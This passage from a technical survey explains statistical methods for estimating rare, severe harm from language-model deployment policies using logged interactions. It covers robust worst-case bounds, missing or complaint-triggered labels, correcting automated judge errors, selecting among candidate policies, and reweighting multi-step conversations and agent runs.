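The outcome model depends on the unknown λ, so Kallus and colleagues use localization, the shortcut described earlier for quantiles, which requires fitting only two outcome models. If the errors satisfy a product-rate condition, the estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples. The theory also assumes that any outcome possible for one request is possible for every request. The worked example violates this assumption because ordinary requests never score 100.

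For a single harm level the analyst does not need this algorithm. The worst-case probability q follows directly from the estimated exceedance probability S:

$$q\log\frac{q}{S}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-S}=\delta,\qquad q>S.$$

For the new policy this gives, per 100,000 requests:

| Distance δ | Score at least 1 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 950 | 6.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,090 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 1,415 | 68 |
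| 0.01 | 2,620 | 336 |

The method is more conservative for rarer harms. A distance of 0.001 can raise the harm rate by about half, but it can make the most severe harm 11 times as frequent. Doubling the share of borderline requests corresponds to a distance of 0.044. At that distance, the worst-case rate for a score of 100 is about 1,070 per 100,000, which is 84 times the rate that the doubling would actually cause.

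The gap arises because the method allows the requests, the actions and the outcomes to change together, so in the worst case the same answer to the same request can be far more dangerous than it was in the log. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, criticise the method as too conservative for this reason and assume instead that the outcome given context and action stays the same. In the worked example, allowing only the shares of ordinary and borderline requests to change would give a worst case of 12.8 at the same distance.

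Guo and colleagues' own method uses an outcome model that reverts to a preset distribution where the logs contain little relevant data. It beat the alternatives in 90% of their tests with a changed policy and in 72% of tests where the mix of contexts could also change. The method needs the new mix of contexts as an input, and its bell-shaped predictions fit harm scores poorly. Its assumption also fails if attackers find ways to do more harm with the same kind of answer. Kallus and colleagues' worst case covers that change.

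A developer who cannot justify a value for δ can work backwards from the decision. If the limit is 10 scores of 100 per 100,000 requests, the new policy stays within it until borderline requests exceed 15.6% of all requests, assuming that they become no more dangerous. The developer can track that share from the first day after release, long before there are enough severe cases to count.

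## When harm labels are missing or come from an automated judge

The methods so far assume that each record has a harm score, but a log usually contains no scores until someone reads the interactions and assigns them. People can review only a small share of a large log, and they often choose interactions that a user complained about or a filter flagged, so the reviewed interactions are not typical. Developers can also use an automated judge, a language model that scores responses for harm. Neither a person nor a judge can score harm that leaves no trace in the log, such as money a user loses weeks later. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) lists missing data, censoring (observation ends before the outcome occurs) and delay among the reasons that outcomes go unrecorded.

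### Reviews triggered by complaints

Suppose users complain about half of all interactions that score 100 and about 1% of the rest, and reviewers read only the complaints. In the worked example, the true rate of interactions that score 100 under the old policy is 2.8 per 100,000. Counting every unreviewed interaction as harmless would give half that rate, while treating the reviewed interactions as typical would give 140 per 100,000, which is 50 times too high.

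One remedy for missing labels is to divide each labelled record's policy weight by the record's probability of being labelled. *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020) develops this method for averages and quantiles. The method assumes that among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of a label does not depend on the outcome. Labels from user complaints violate this assumption because users are more likely to complain when they have been harmed.

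Sun, Haneuse and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating weighted quantile treatment effects with missing outcome data by double sampling*, avoid the assumption by collecting more data. They compare weight loss after two kinds of surgery, using health records in which patients who fail to lose weight may be more likely to have complete data. Investigators follow up a random sample of the patients with missing outcomes. For a safety log, reviewers would read every complaint (R = 1) and a random share η of the other interactions (K = 1). The weighted estimate is then

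$$\hat S(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Big[R_i+\frac{K_i(1-R_i)}{\eta_i}\Big]\mathbf 1\{Y_i\ge t\}.$$

Interactions with complaints keep their policy weight, and randomly chosen interactions without complaints represent the rest of that group, so it no longer matters why users complain. However, the follow-up has to find the true outcome. If the harm happened outside the log, reviewers have to contact the user, and some users will not reply. As Sun and colleagues note, the analyst must then estimate the follow-up probabilities and again assume that whether a user replies is unrelated to the outcome.

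### Judge errors at the severe end

An automated judge can label every record, but even a low error rate matters when harm is rare. Let θ be the true share of interactions that reach a harm level. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that a judge will report:

$$\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)\times\text{false-positive rate}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge catches. Suppose a judge catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other interactions at each level. The worked example then gives these rates per 100,000 requests:

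| Level | Old policy, true | Old policy, judged | New policy, true | New policy, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 950 | 1,049 | 950 | 1,049 |
| At least 10 | 65 | 165 | 137 | 237 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 103 | 6.4 | 106 |

The judge overstates the harm rate by about 10%, which may be acceptable. But under the new policy, it makes scores of 100 look 17 times as common as they are. It also hides the effect of the policy change, since the true rate of these scores more than doubles while the judged rate rises by 3.5%. If the false positives count as scores of 100, they also raise the new policy's mean harm from 0.028 to 0.128. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for accuracy, which judges tend to overstate when it is low and understate when it is high.

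The difference between the policies is still about right, at 3.6 per 100,000, but only if the judge is equally accurate on full and cautious answers. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of full answers to borderline requests and 0.2% of cautious ones. The new policy replaces some cautious answers with full ones, which would reduce false positives by 4 per 100,000 requests and make severe harm appear to fall slightly.

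Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Judges graded two language models' answers to biology questions, and Fiedler corrected the grades using error rates measured on only one of the models. The corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula above for θ:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{judged rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

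For rare harm, the developer needs an extremely precise estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. To estimate the new policy's probability of a score of 100 to within 20%, the developer would have to know the judge's 0.1% false-positive rate to within about 0.0013 percentage points. That takes about 6 million harmless interactions with human labels. Estimating the same probability directly, without a judge, would take 390,000 labelled interactions from the new policy.

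Fiedler recommends checking the denominator, Youden's J, before trusting a corrected estimate. A low J is a warning, but a high J is not enough reason to trust the estimate when harm is rare. In this example J is 0.999, just below its maximum of 1.

Judges also miss cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported figure, not just publish the two together. The misses can be large in a rare category. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026), Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues had experts and a language model code casenotes from outreach to homeless people for progress towards housing. The experts put 4.6% of notes in the highest and rarest category, while the model's share was 3.6 percentage points lower. Fine-tuning on expert labels removed the average gap, though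 the 95% interval still ran from −2.2 to +1.7 points.

A general accuracy test may miss these problems. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of producing no false positives when a developer tests it on 500 harmless interactions. A judge can also separate harmful from harmless interactions almost perfectly and still confuse two levels of severity. If it scores 5% of true 10s as 100s, the estimated rate of 100s under the new policy doubles, although these errors affect fewer than one interaction in 10,000. The developer has to check the judge at the severity level that the decision depends on, using enough cases just below that level.

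### A second doubly robust correction

An analyst can use the judge on every record and correct its errors with a smaller set of human labels. Let mᵢ be the judge's prediction of whether record i reaches level t, either yes or no or a probability. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a person labelled the record, and let λᵢ be the known probability of choosing it for review. For single decisions and exceedance probabilities, the estimator of Chae and colleagues becomes

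$$\hat S(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat s(t;x_i,a)+w_i\big(m_i-\hat s(t;x_i,a_i)\big)+\frac{C_i}{\lambda_i}\,w_i\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_i\ge t\}-m_i\big)\Big].$$

Without the last term, this is the usual doubly robust estimator with the judge's prediction in place of the harm label. The last term corrects the judge's errors, and its weight is the policy weight times the labelling weight. Since Cᵢ/λᵢ averages to 1, the judge's predictions cancel on average. If the action probabilities are also known, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is.

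Incomplete labelling adds this amount to the variance:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\beta\Big[w^2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\ge t\}-m\big)^2\Big].$$

When harm is rare, severe cases that the judge misses and people seldom review increase the standard error most. The log of 1.1 million requests in the worked example contains about 31 scores of 100. Suppose the judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other interactions. Reviewers read all the flagged interactions, about 1,100, and a random 1% of the rest, about 11,000. The relative standard error is then 66%, compared with 20% with complete labels, and the increase comes entirely from the three or so cases the judge misses.

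The analyst would probably not notice the missed cases, because there is a 97% chance that the random reviews include none of them. The estimate is then about 10% too low on average, while the standard error calculated from the labels still comes out at about 20%. If reviewers do find a missed case and it was a full answer, its combined weight of 300 adds 27 per 100,000 to the estimate, more than four times the true rate.

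Chae and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the best probability of labelling a record is proportional to its policy weight times the typical size of the judge's error, given what is known before the review. Under this rule, reviewers in the example should read flagged interactions about 90 times as often as unflagged ones with the same policy weight, which is close to what they did. If they also limited the 11,000 random reviews to borderline requests, the relative standard error would fall from 66% to 28%. But this relies on knowing that ordinary requests never score 100, because a record with no chance of review creates the same kind of gap as an action that the old policy never took.

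On the casenotes, Chae and colleagues' targeted design matched the precision of random labelling with 26% to 31% fewer expert labels when estimating improvements in housing. That reduction was for a common outcome, with 30% to 50% of the full set labelled. A developer with millions of interactions can label a far smaller share, and few labels give wide intervals even for a common outcome. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimate to measure how well a judge picks the best of several responses. The 95% interval was 18.8% to 23.2% with labels for all 5,000 prompts, and 17.3% to 29.1% with labels for a random tenth of them.

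*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a random labelled sample and a much larger unlabelled one. For an exceedance probability, the method would add the average difference between human and judged labels in the small sample to the judged rate in the large one. For a quantile, it makes this correction at every possible value and keeps the values consistent with the data. The resulting intervals are valid in large samples for any judge. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (2026) finds that a direct extension to quantiles that depend on context is hard to compute and can give intervals that are too wide. The paper reduces both problems by smoothing the loss function.

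For rare harm, adding a judge in this way can make the interval wider. The judge described above disagrees with people on about 0.1% of interactions, while only 0.0064% of the new policy's interactions score 100. With a random labelled sample from the new policy, the corrected interval is about four times as wide as one that ignores the judge. A refinement called PPI++ scales down the judge's contribution to minimise the variance, but even then the variance is only 5% lower here than without the judge. A judge is therefore more useful for deciding which interactions people should review than for adjusting a random sample.

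### Hidden Tails: when the missing labels stay missing

Sometimes nobody can recover a random sample of the missing labels, for example because the users have left. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows what an evaluator can still learn about a tail average from the remaining labels. The paper studies predictors of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, and its tail average is the average prediction error among the worst share of cases.

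When labels are missing, unlimited data from the same process can fail to show which of two predictors is better, even if every case had a positive chance of getting a label. Suppose that 25% of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and that nothing else distinguishes the cases. One predictor always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so each is wrong on half the labelled cases. If every missing label is 0, the first predictor is wrong on 12.5% of all cases, and its average error over the half of cases where it does worst is 0.25. The second is wrong on 87.5% of all cases, and its corresponding average is 1. If every missing label is 1, the ranking reverses.

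To narrow the possibilities, Mansouri limits how much hidden and labelled cases may differ. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of the outcome may differ by at most a factor of Γ. (The previous section used Γ for a limit on unrecorded causes of the action.) If the outcome has probability p among labelled cases, its probability among hidden ones lies between

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

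With p = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the range is 1/3 to 2/3. At Γ = 1, hidden and labelled cases with the same features have the same distribution.

The limits on the tail average come from the earlier minimisation formula, which averages the amount by which each case's error exceeds a cutoff. For the upper limit, the analyst finds which label would give each hidden case the larger error and assigns that label the highest probability Γ allows. For the lower limit, the analyst assigns it the lowest. Changing the cutoff never reverses which label has the larger error, so the same hidden outcomes are the worst possible at every cutoff. Mansouri uses this to prove that the limits are sharp, meaning that both limits and every value between them are possible given the records and Γ. In one example, half the cases have labels, a third of those labels are 1, and the predictor always gives a probability of 0.2.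 With Γ = 2, the average squared error among the worst half can be anything from 0.36 to 0.54.

More records make the limits more precise but do not eliminate the gap between them caused by hidden labels. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the average interval from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of the width due to hidden labels stayed at 0.095.

Double robustness also weakens when Γ is above 1. At Γ = 1, exact labelling probabilities remove the bias, as exact action probabilities do in the usual doubly robust estimator. With a larger Γ, the limits are curved functions of p, so an error in p leaves a bias proportional to the square of that error even when the labelling probabilities are exact. Mansouri's bound on this bias is Γ(Γ − 1) times the outcome model's mean squared error, divided by the tail share α. For Γ = 3, a typical error of 0.03 and the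 worst 5% of cases, the bound is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mansouri tested the method on 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in each of 20 trials. The odds of an outcome staying visible were a third as high for a default as for a repaid loan with the same features, so the correct Γ was 3. With Γ = 3, the estimated intervals contained the true tail average in 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and tail share. After Mansouri widened the intervals for sampling error, they contained it in 19 or 20. When Γ was set to 1, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons but got 16 wrong. With Γ = 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs by their worst 5% of errors, all correctly, but could not rank any pair by the worst 10%.

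The experiment also tested which hidden labels to recover. Mansouri ranked loans by the range of default probabilities that Γ allowed, multiplied by how much the excess error depended on the label. Recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order narrowed the estimated gap between the limits by a median of 61%, compared with 16% for random recovery. Choosing the loans with the most uncertain predictions did not narrow the gap, because when a prediction is close to 0.5, the squared error is about the same whether or not the borrower defaults. These results are for one fixed model and one fixed cutoff.

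Part of this carries over to deployment policies. At a single harm level, the outcome is yes or no, and when harm is rare, a limit on the odds is nearly the same as a limit on the probability. Suppose reviewers labelled 10% of every kind of interaction, and the reweighted labels give a rate of 6.4 interactions with a score of 100 per 100,000 interactions. With Γ = 3, the true rate could be between 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4 times and 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 times that figure, or 2.6 to 18 per 100,000.

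The sharp bounds on the tail average do not automatically extend to a harm score with several levels, and Mansouri leaves that extension to future work. The bounds also cover only hidden outcomes of the action taken, so predicting a new policy's harm still requires overlap and recorded causes. When no labelled case of a certain kind was severe, an estimate of p = 0 makes the upper limit zero for every finite Γ, and Mansouri warns against trusting such certainty when it comes from a fitted model. For rare harm, most groups of similar interactions will have no severe labelled cases.

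### Choosing among several candidate policies

When a developer estimates harm for many candidate policies and picks the best, the estimate for that policy is probably too favorable, because chance helps determine which one looks best. Shihab and colleagues designed StepCOPS to select a language-model configuration with a guarantee that accounts for this bias. Their 24 candidates combined six models, two system prompts and two levels of randomness in word choice. The test used new responses rather than reweighted logs, with each candidate answering prompts from 11 benchmarks on safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and factual accuracy.

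Three language-model judges scored each response from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. The final score was the median minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest judges' scores, so disagreement lowered it. The aim was to certify a floor for each candidate, meaning a score that at least 90% of its responses reach.

StepCOPS uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate and 2,500 new ones to test it. If the floor were too high, at least 10% of responses would fall below it, or about 250 of the 2,500. The exact binomial test calculates the probability of seeing as few low scores as the candidate had, or fewer, if the true share were 10%:

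$$p_k=\Pr\{\text{Binomial}(2500,\,0.10)\le X_k\}.$$

Holm's method then corrects for testing 24 floors. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. In one run, the candidate with the tenth-smallest p-value had 209 responses below its proposed floor of 62.4. Its p-value of 0.0029 was below Holm's limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 but above the simpler Bonferroni limit of 0.05/24 = 0.0021. StepCOPS selected this candidate because it had the highest certified floor. The guarantee holds even though the candidates answer the same prompts and their scores are related.

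Over 500 trials, the selected candidate's floor was valid 96.4% of the time, compared with a target of 95%. StepCOPS declined to choose in 2.4% of trials. The candidate with the best mean score ranked 18th of 24 by its 10% quantile. Selecting with StepCOPS instead of by the mean raised the 10% quantile from 49.6 to 65.1 and lowered the mean from 82.4 to 78.6.

Shihab and colleagues state that "the guarantee applies to the fixed jury score, not directly to human safety". The combined score had a false-pass rate of 5.3% against the benchmarks' own evaluators, compared with 8.7% to 11.0% for single judges. Adding more judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that language-model judges tend to make related errors, so their majority vote is less accurate than it would be if their errors were independent. In StepCOPS, rewording a refusal without changing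 its meaning shifted the combined score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases.

The worst 10% is also a much larger tail than the one that matters for severe harm. With 24 candidates and 2,500 test prompts, the strictest Holm comparison cannot certify a failure rate below about 0.25%, even for a candidate with no failures. That limit is nearly 40 times the new policy's probability of a score of 100 in the worked example. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 62,000 prompts without a failure.

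A developer comparing policies on old logs can still use Holm's method, which works with any valid p-values, including related ones from the same log. The developer would have to replace the binomial test with a test for weighted averages, because reweighted records do not count equally.

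## Conversations and agent runs with many steps

The estimators so far treat each interaction as one decision with one harm score. Harm can also build up over a conversation, or over an agent's run, in which a language model takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. A new policy then changes a whole sequence of actions, and each action affects the requests and tool results that follow. To reweight a logged run, the analyst multiplies the weights of all its H steps:

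$$w_{1:H}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\beta(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The state, s_h, is the context at step h, including what happened earlier in the run. If the weights at different steps are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of their second moments. In the worked example, the second moment is 1.1 for a randomly chosen request and 2 for a borderline one. The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the second moment, so 100,000 logged runs shrink as follows:

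| Steps | Second moment, mixed requests | Effective sample size | Second moment, all borderline | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 90,900 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 38,600 | 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 14,900 | about 1 million | about 1 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 7 | about 10³⁰ | about 1 |

The last two columns matter most for severe harm, because a user who makes one borderline request may well make more. In a conversation with 20 borderline requests, the new policy gives 12 full answers on average. Under the old policy, only about one in 10,000 such conversations contains that many. The log therefore has very few conversations like those the new policy would produce.

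Effective sample sizes this small occur in practice. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated two language-model policies on the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size was about 2 for each policy, even though they capped every single-step weight at 20. *TeamTR* (2026) reports the same measure for a team of three AI agents solving mathematics problems. When old runs were reweighted after an update to one agent, the effective sample size was 42% of the original sample. It was 18% after updates to two agents, which is about 42% of 42%.

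If the two policies are different language models, every token (a word or part of a word) is a step. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that small shifts in token probabilities can then let a few samples dominate. If the importance weight has a second moment of only 1.01 per token, its second moment over a 500-token response is about 145.

### Why total harm is harder than mean harm

To estimate mean harm, the analyst doesn't have to weight the harm at every step by the full product of weights. Mean total harm is the sum of the mean harms at each step, and harm at step 3 can't depend on later actions, so estimating it requires only the first three weights. Jiang and Li built their doubly robust estimator for sequences on this step-by-step form.

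The event that total harm reaches t does not split up in this way. If t is 10, two answers that each score 5 reach it together, but neither reaches it alone. Whether the second answer brings the total to t depends on the harm already done, so the analyst has to keep a running total.

Some of the saving is still available when harm is a running total. Harm scores are never negative, so once a run's total reaches t, it cannot fall back below t. The analyst can therefore stop multiplying weights at the step where the total reaches t. If every request in the worked example comes from the same mix and the event is a score of 100, stopping there halves the number of records needed for 20-step conversations and cuts it to a ninth for 100-step conversations.

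### A recursion for the distribution of total harm

In their 2022 paper, Huang and colleagues turn the running total into a recursion, extending one that Sobel published in 1982 for rewards without randomness. Let S_h(t; s) be the probability that the harm from step h onwards reaches t under the new policy, starting from state s. Written for harm without discounting, the recursion is

$$S_h(t;s)=\mathbb E_\beta\big[w_h\,S_{h+1}(t-Y_h;\,s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s\big],\qquad S_{H+1}(t)=\mathbf 1\{t\le 0\}.$$

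If this step does 5 points of harm, the remaining steps must do t − 5.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model's prediction, S̄, at every step. The analyst fits a model of harm and of the next state, runs the new policy inside it to obtain S̄, and then works backwards through each logged run:

$$\hat S_h(t)=\bar S_h(t;s_h)+w_h\big(\hat S_{h+1}(t-Y_h)-\bar S_h(t;s_h,a_h)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of Ŝ₁(t) over all runs. When runs have only one step, this is the single-step estimator described earlier. Once a run has reached t, the model predicts 1 whatever happens next, so the later corrections are zero and the product of weights stops growing.

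The policies from the worked example can also be compared on conversations with two borderline requests. A full answer now scores 5 with probability 0.5 and a cautious answer scores 5 with probability 0.1; otherwise the score is 0. Under the new policy, each answer scores 5 with probability 0.34, so the total reaches 10 with probability 0.34² = 0.1156. Under the old policy, these probabilities are 0.18 and 0.18² = 0.0324. Switching to the new policy therefore multiplies the probability of harm per answer by 1.9 and the probability of a total of 10 by 3.6.

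Suppose the model is exactly right and a conversation has two full answers that both score 5. The calculation starts at the second step, where 5 more points are needed, and gives 0.34 + 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.84. At the first step, the model's prediction after a full answer is 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, so the result is 0.1156 + 3 × (1.84 − 0.17) = 5.13.

| Logged conversation | Plain weighting | Doubly robust |
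|---|---|---|
| Full answer scores 5, full answer scores 5 | 9 | 5.13 |
| Full answer scores 5, cautious answer scores 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Cautious answer scores 0, any second answer | 0 | 0.10 |

The second conversation never reaches 10, but its first action is the one the new policy prefers, and that action leads halfway there. The doubly robust estimator uses this information, and its variance is 42% lower than that of plain weighting. If each answer were 50 times less likely to do harm, the reduction would be only 0.7%, for the same reason as with single decisions.

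### What no estimator can beat

Huang and colleagues prove two lower limits on the error. One is the counterpart for whole runs of the worst-case limit described earlier for single decisions. It puts the expected largest error at no less than a constant times

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_\beta[w_{1:H}^2]/n}.$$

If harm is scored from 0 to D, the limit for the average harm in the worst fraction α of runs is D/α times as large. Plain weighting matches these rates, so no method can improve on it in general by more than a constant factor.

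The proof treats every possible run as a separate action, so the outcome of one run gives no information about another. A method that learns from similar runs may do better. This form of the limit also requires a log larger than a constant times the ratio of the largest squared weight to the second moment. For 20 mixed requests, that ratio is about 2 × 10¹⁸. For smaller logs, the proof adds a term for runs that the new policy would produce but that are too rare in the log.

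The other limit, a Cramér–Rao bound, applies to unbiased estimators at a single level t. Let Z_h be the harm done up to step h. Consistent with the recursion, the variance is at least

$$\frac1n\Big\{\mathrm{Var}\big[S_1(t;s_1)\big]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\beta\Big[w_{1:h}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(S_{h+1}(t-Z_h;s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h,Z_{h-1}\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit when its model is perfect. The remaining variance comes from chance in the harm and in the next state at each step, multiplied by the squared weights up to that step. The result covers processes in which the current state and the harm so far identify the path that led there, such as a conversation whose state is its full transcript. The variance of any unbiased estimator that treats every transcript as its own state therefore still depends on the product of weights. To avoid this, an analyst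 must assume that some different transcripts are equivalent for predicting what happens next.

Huang and colleagues tested the estimator on runs of up to 200 steps. In Cliffwalk, the grid world mentioned earlier, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for entering the cliff. They added a 5% chance at each step of slipping towards the cliff. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent chose among six insulin doses and lost points when blood sugar was too high or too low. The logging policy mixed the target policy with random actions. They repeated the Cliffwalk experiment 1,000 times and the diabetes experiment 100 times.

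In both environments, the doubly robust estimator and a variant with normalized weights had lower errors than every weighting method for the distribution, the mean and the tail average. The model alone could do better at very small sample sizes, but in Cliffwalk it estimated the high-cost end of the distribution poorly. Both environments favor a model because the analyst can count transitions between grid cells or a manageable number of blood-sugar ranges. The tail average covered the worst quarter of runs, so the tests provide little evidence about harm that occurs in one run in 10,000.

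### Fitted distributional evaluation

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, avoid products of weights by learning from single steps. In terms of harm, the method works like this:

1. Start with any guess at the distribution of future harm for each state and action.
2. For each logged step, let the new policy choose an action in the state that followed. Take the guessed distribution for that state and action, multiply the harm by a discount factor γ, and add the harm recorded at the logged step.
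3. Refit the model to predict these distributions from the logged states and actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model in place of the guess.

The refitting requires a measure of distance between distributions, and an unsuitable one can ruin the result. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, performed badly in the tests because repeated updates are not guaranteed to bring the model closer to the truth. The squared gap between the two cumulative curves, summed over all scores, works. It is one of the functional Bregman divergences, a large family of measures for which the correct update is the unique best fit.

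When there are finitely many states and actions and harm is bounded, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps. The error bound depends on the length of a run through 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and does not grow exponentially with that length. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the log, so guaranteeing a given accuracy takes more logged steps when some situations are rare.

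The guarantee requires three assumptions. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next (the Markov property), and the logs must cover the states and actions that the new policy reaches. The model must also represent every distribution that step 2 can produce, a condition called completeness, which Hong and colleagues concede may be too restrictive in practice. Discounting is another drawback for safety because, with γ = 0.99, harm 50 steps later counts for only about 60% of its value.

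The error measure can also be small when the estimate is badly wrong about severe harm. In the simplest case, the Wasserstein-1 distance, the error is the area between the true and estimated cumulative curves. In the single-step worked example, an estimate that changed every score of 100 to 10 would miss all the worst harm, but its error would be only 0.000064 × 90 ≈ 0.006 points.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games with up to 10,000 logged steps. It was more accurate than existing methods in most games. The target policy made random moves 30% of the time and the main logging policy 40%, so the two were similar. Tests using other logging policies with worse coverage led to similar conclusions.

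Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, model all quantiles of the total with a neural network and show that this takes the same sample size as estimating a single mean by conventional methods. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates the joint distribution of several totals, so a developer could keep different kinds of harm separate. Its method, too, requires the Markov property, overlap, and no unrecorded causes at any step.

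### Occupancy ratios and simulated environments

Another approach replaces the product with one ratio per step, which divides how often the new policy reaches a state and action by how often they occur in the log. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) combines these ratios with an outcome model in a doubly robust estimator of the mean. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses such ratios to evaluate agents from logged runs. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) learn the ratio by repeated fitting and replace completeness with the weaker condition that the model can represent the true ratio.

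These methods estimate means, and Huang and colleagues leave the extension to distributions for future work. For one fixed level t, an analyst can in principle add the running total of harm to the state, then record a 1 at the step where the total first reaches t and a 0 at every other step. The exceedance probability is then the mean of the sum of these values over the run. However, the log must cover every relevant combination of state and running total, including those that occur after a run has already done much harm.

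When the logs don't cover some of the new policy's actions, van der Laan and Kallus count only what happens before the first uncovered step. This gives a lower bound on harm, because it leaves out any harm from that step onward.

An analyst can also learn a simulator of the environment and run the new agent inside it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities for a run spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Across six comparisons, the simulator's ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for plain weighting. Five of the comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent,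 which differed in how often they acted at random. A correct ranking of mean scores doesn't show that the simulator reproduces rare failures, and Liu and colleagues give no overall error bound.

### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

The full transcript usually contains everything an agent used to choose its actions, so weighting by whole runs can be valid even if the user's intentions or the condition of an outside system are hidden. But transcripts almost never repeat, so methods that learn from single steps need a shorter summary of the state, which may omit something important. For example, if a user splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests, the latest message alone does not reveal the danger. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unasked, treats users' goals and needs as hidden and models the problem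 as partly observable.

Users also adapt to the system. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which people ask for help with a routine email and move on to a difficult one if the draft is excellent. An old model and a new one both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new model also writes excellent drafts far more often, so its users attempt difficult emails more often. Over two rounds its success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the old model. A test on the same requests would favor the new model, but a live experiment would favor the old one. Similarly, a policy that causes less harm on every kind of request could cause more in total if it attracted dangerous requests more often.

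Reweighting whole runs, unlike reweighting single turns, accounts for how users adapt within a conversation, because the log records how they responded to each kind of answer. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated their health coach turn by turn and do not claim an unbiased estimate of its long-term value. Neither kind of reweighting accounts for users who change their behavior in later conversations after learning what the new policy allows.

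The evidence on how much users change is mixed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that individual users changed comparatively little over time, and that shifts in the overall mix of requests came mainly from new users with different habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found a significant change in how much their phrasing varied between sessions. Switching models is more like a policy change than the passage of time is, but these users chose to switch, and the study measured phrasing, not harm. Attackers have a stronger reason to adapt than ordinary users do.

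Tool use can make runs dependent on one another, because an agent that edits a shared file or sends a message can change the conditions for later runs. Websites and software may also change between logging and release.

### Treating a whole conversation as one decision

The product of weights disappears if the system makes its random choice once per conversation. Suppose the developer assigns a random 5% of conversations to the new policy from start to finish. Each of them has a weight of 20, the others have a weight of zero, and the effective sample size is 5% of the log however long the conversations are. Step-by-step reweighting with a second moment of 1.1 per step gives a smaller effective sample size once conversations exceed 31 steps. With assignment by conversation, the harm score is the total harm of the conversation, and all the single-step methods apply. However, the assigned users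 are exposed to the new policy, as in any live experiment. If users return often, the developer should assign whole accounts instead, so that the estimate also includes the effects of adaptation between conversations.

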